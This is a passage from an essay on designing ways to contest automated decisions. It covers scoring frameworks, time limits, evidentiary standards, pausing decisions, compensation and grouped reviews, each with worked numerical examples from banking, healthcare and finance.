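| Auditing | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
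| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.927 |

The last column contains a mistake. Moreira and colleagues rate openness 1 out of 2 after the moderately feasible changes, which should earn 0.060, but they credit 0.120. If the rating is right, the total should be 0.867. The rating could instead be a misprint for 2, since the changes include contestation channels for patients, in which case the total of 0.927 is correct.

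A bigger problem is that the score gives explanation too much weight. A system with a fully explainable model, complete records, independent audits and popular explanations would score 0.59 even if nobody could challenge its decisions. The X-ray system scores lower, even though its clinicians can object. The safeguards item is also too coarse. It can only be rated 0 or 1, so the system gets full marks even though Moreira and colleagues describe the hospital's safeguards as minimal.

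The way adaptivity is scored is a problem for predictability. A system scores 0 if it never changes in response to challenges, 1 if it makes reactive adjustments and 2 if it learns continuously. Moving from 1 to 2 accounts for 0.050 of the 0.071 points that the X-ray system gains from the highly feasible changes. A hospital could get those points by letting its model retrain itself constantly, but it would then be using a version that nobody had tested. None of the eight properties measures stability. Clear deadlines for resolving disputes are one of ten yes-or-no items under ease of contestation, so they add only 0.007 points.

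Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective judgments, and they let users add properties. One natural addition is the share of undisputed decisions that stay the same after an update. Without such a property, the score works better as a checklist for finding gaps, such as the lack of any appeal for patients, than as a target.

### Time limits

A time limit on challenges protects people who rely on a decision. In the example for the cost rule, suppose the cost of disturbing the decision starts at zero and grows by $10 a day as people make plans around it, instead of staying at $100. After 75 days, even a decision that is certainly wrong is no longer worth challenging, because the expected benefit of $800 equals the $50 review plus $750 in disruption. If the disruption grew by $10 an hour, the limit would be about three days. This is roughly why an exchange allows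 30 minutes to dispute a trade and Medicare allows about two months to appeal a denial.

People need to know about a decision before they can dispute it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a procedure that Lyons and colleagues describe, which begins with notices of the decision and of the right to contest it. If a 30-day time limit starts when the system decides and the letter takes three weeks to arrive, the person has nine days left. Starting the limit when the person receives the notice is fairer, but the other parties then know less exactly when the decision becomes final.

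Short time limits are also easier to justify if people could object beforehand. Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest in an article for the University of Melbourne that letting people check and correct the information a system uses may reduce the need for later challenges.

Reviewers also need deadlines, and designers have to decide what happens when reviewers miss them. In Medicare, a late decision counts as a denial, whereas an American liver patient gets the requested score and a credit bureau must delete a record it hasn't verified in time. The best default is usually the one that does less harm if it's wrong. It also shouldn't reward whoever caused the delay, because then an insurer, for example, could save money by answering slowly.

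### What a challenger has to show

Designers should set triggering and overturn standards separately because they serve different purposes. The triggering standard determines how many cases reach a reviewer and how many of those are likely to be mistakes. Suppose a system has refused 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, with the same costs as in the original example.

| What people must provide to get a review | Reviews | Wrong refusals among them | Wrong refusals corrected | Net value |
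|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every refusal is reviewed | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | −$160,000 |
| A short statement of what is wrong | 200 | 80 | 64 | $22,000 |
| Documents that prove the mistake | 40 | 36 | about 29 | $22,400 |

The numbers of challengers are invented, but the difficulty they illustrate is common. The second and third standards have almost the same net value. The second corrects more than twice as many mistakes, but it costs more to run, and its reviewers reverse about 12 correct refusals. A designer who looked only at net value would narrowly choose the third. But the right to be heard is a good reason to choose the second, and so is the difficulty many wronged people have in getting documents.

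Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. In Huang and Grote's account, the affected person has to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that a contested decision was fair. One compromise is to set a separate standard for each side, so that the person has to raise a serious doubt and the operator then has to defend the decision with its records. This is reasonable for a bank, which knows far more about its model than an applicant does. It works less well if the affected person holds the decisive evidence, such as proof of a new job.

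Different types of evidence can also meet different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a weaker kind, an explanation that reveals only an error somewhere near a refused applicant's case. That is enough to justify a review, but to reverse the refusal, the applicant would need evidence about her own case, such as a corrected record that changes the model's answer.

The standard for overturning a decision should be higher when the reversal harms someone else. A bank can approve one more borrower without harming the next applicant, but a review board that raises one patient's liver score moves other patients down the transplant waiting list.

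### Pausing before reversing

Pausing a decision until someone has checked it is most useful when reversing it later can't repair the damage. Suppose a wrong decision would cause $600 of irreversible harm and a pause costs $100. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of error is above one in six. Below that, it is better to let the decision take effect and review it afterwards.

Designers also have to decide who can pause a decision. If every challenge pauses a decision automatically, people who gain from delay have a reason to file one even if they expect to lose. A borrower could hold off a justified debt collection for months by filing one objection after another. The credit card law limits this problem by letting the cardholder withhold only the disputed amount.

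Software can also start a pause. The second system in Alfrink and colleagues' framework would flag decisions on which the two systems disagree. Suppose the first system gets 5 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, the second gets 10 per cent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree 140 times, and the first system is wrong in 45 of those cases, or 32 per cent. That is just above the 28 per cent threshold, so reviewing these cases is worthwhile. Reviewers could catch 45 of the first system's 50 mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. If developers trained both systems on similar data, the two would often make the same mistakes, which the check would miss.

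Whether a pause helps people depends on the situation it leaves them in. An insurer that keeps paying for a nursing home during an appeal protects the patient, who might otherwise lose the bed and gain little from winning. An exchange can halt trading in a share for five minutes with little danger, but a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may do more harm than one that drives on.

### Compensation in place of reversal

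Sometimes too many people have relied on a wrong decision for it to be changed. Alfrink and colleagues list compensation as a possible remedy, alongside a new decision and a reversal. If an exchange lets a mistaken trade stand and the firm at fault compensates whoever lost money, anyone who has hedged the trade keeps both sides of their position.

Compensation works only if money can make up for the loss and somebody has a duty to pay. A bank can refund the extra interest that a borrower paid because of a false record, but no payment can make up for a liver that went to someone else or treatment that came too late. Compensation can also be slow, because the parties may argue about the amount for longer than it would have taken to review the decision.

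An institution can also pay too little for its mistakes if it compensates only the people who challenge them. Suppose each wrong decision costs someone $1,000 and only one in eight of those affected makes a claim. An institution that repays each claimant in full pays an average of $125 per mistake, so it has little reason to prevent mistakes when doing so costs more than that. A regulator could require it to search its records and pay everyone affected by the same error, or set penalties that reflect the unclaimed losses.

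### Grouping similar challenges

Most appeal procedures deal with one person at a time, even when hundreds of people object to the same thing. Moreira and colleagues point out that individual complaints may not fix a systemic harm unless somebody combines them. Alfrink and colleagues report proposals to publish appeal cases, so that people can compare their treatment with how others were treated, and to let representatives act for a group.

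Grouping similar objections can save a lot of work. If 300 people object to how a bank treats part-time income, separate reviews at $50 each cost $15,000, and different reviewers may reach different answers. One thorough review of the rule might cost $5,000 and settle all 300 objections the same way. The bank can also apply the result to people who never complained, which removes much of the advantage that confident or well-advised applicants have.

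The bank should group cases by the record, rule or model version that people dispute, not by similar wording, because a template letter may contain many different complaints. It also has to keep individual facts separate, so that it can correct a part-time worker's wrongly recorded income immediately instead of waiting for a decision about the rule.

A mistake in a grouped review affects everyone in the group, so the review justifies a more careful procedure than a single appeal, perhaps with an outside expert and time for other affected people to comment. Changing the rule may also disrupt the plans of people who relied on the old one. The bank could correct past refusals immediately, announce the new rule several months before it applies to other applicants, and honour the old rule for anyone who has already acted on the bank's advice.
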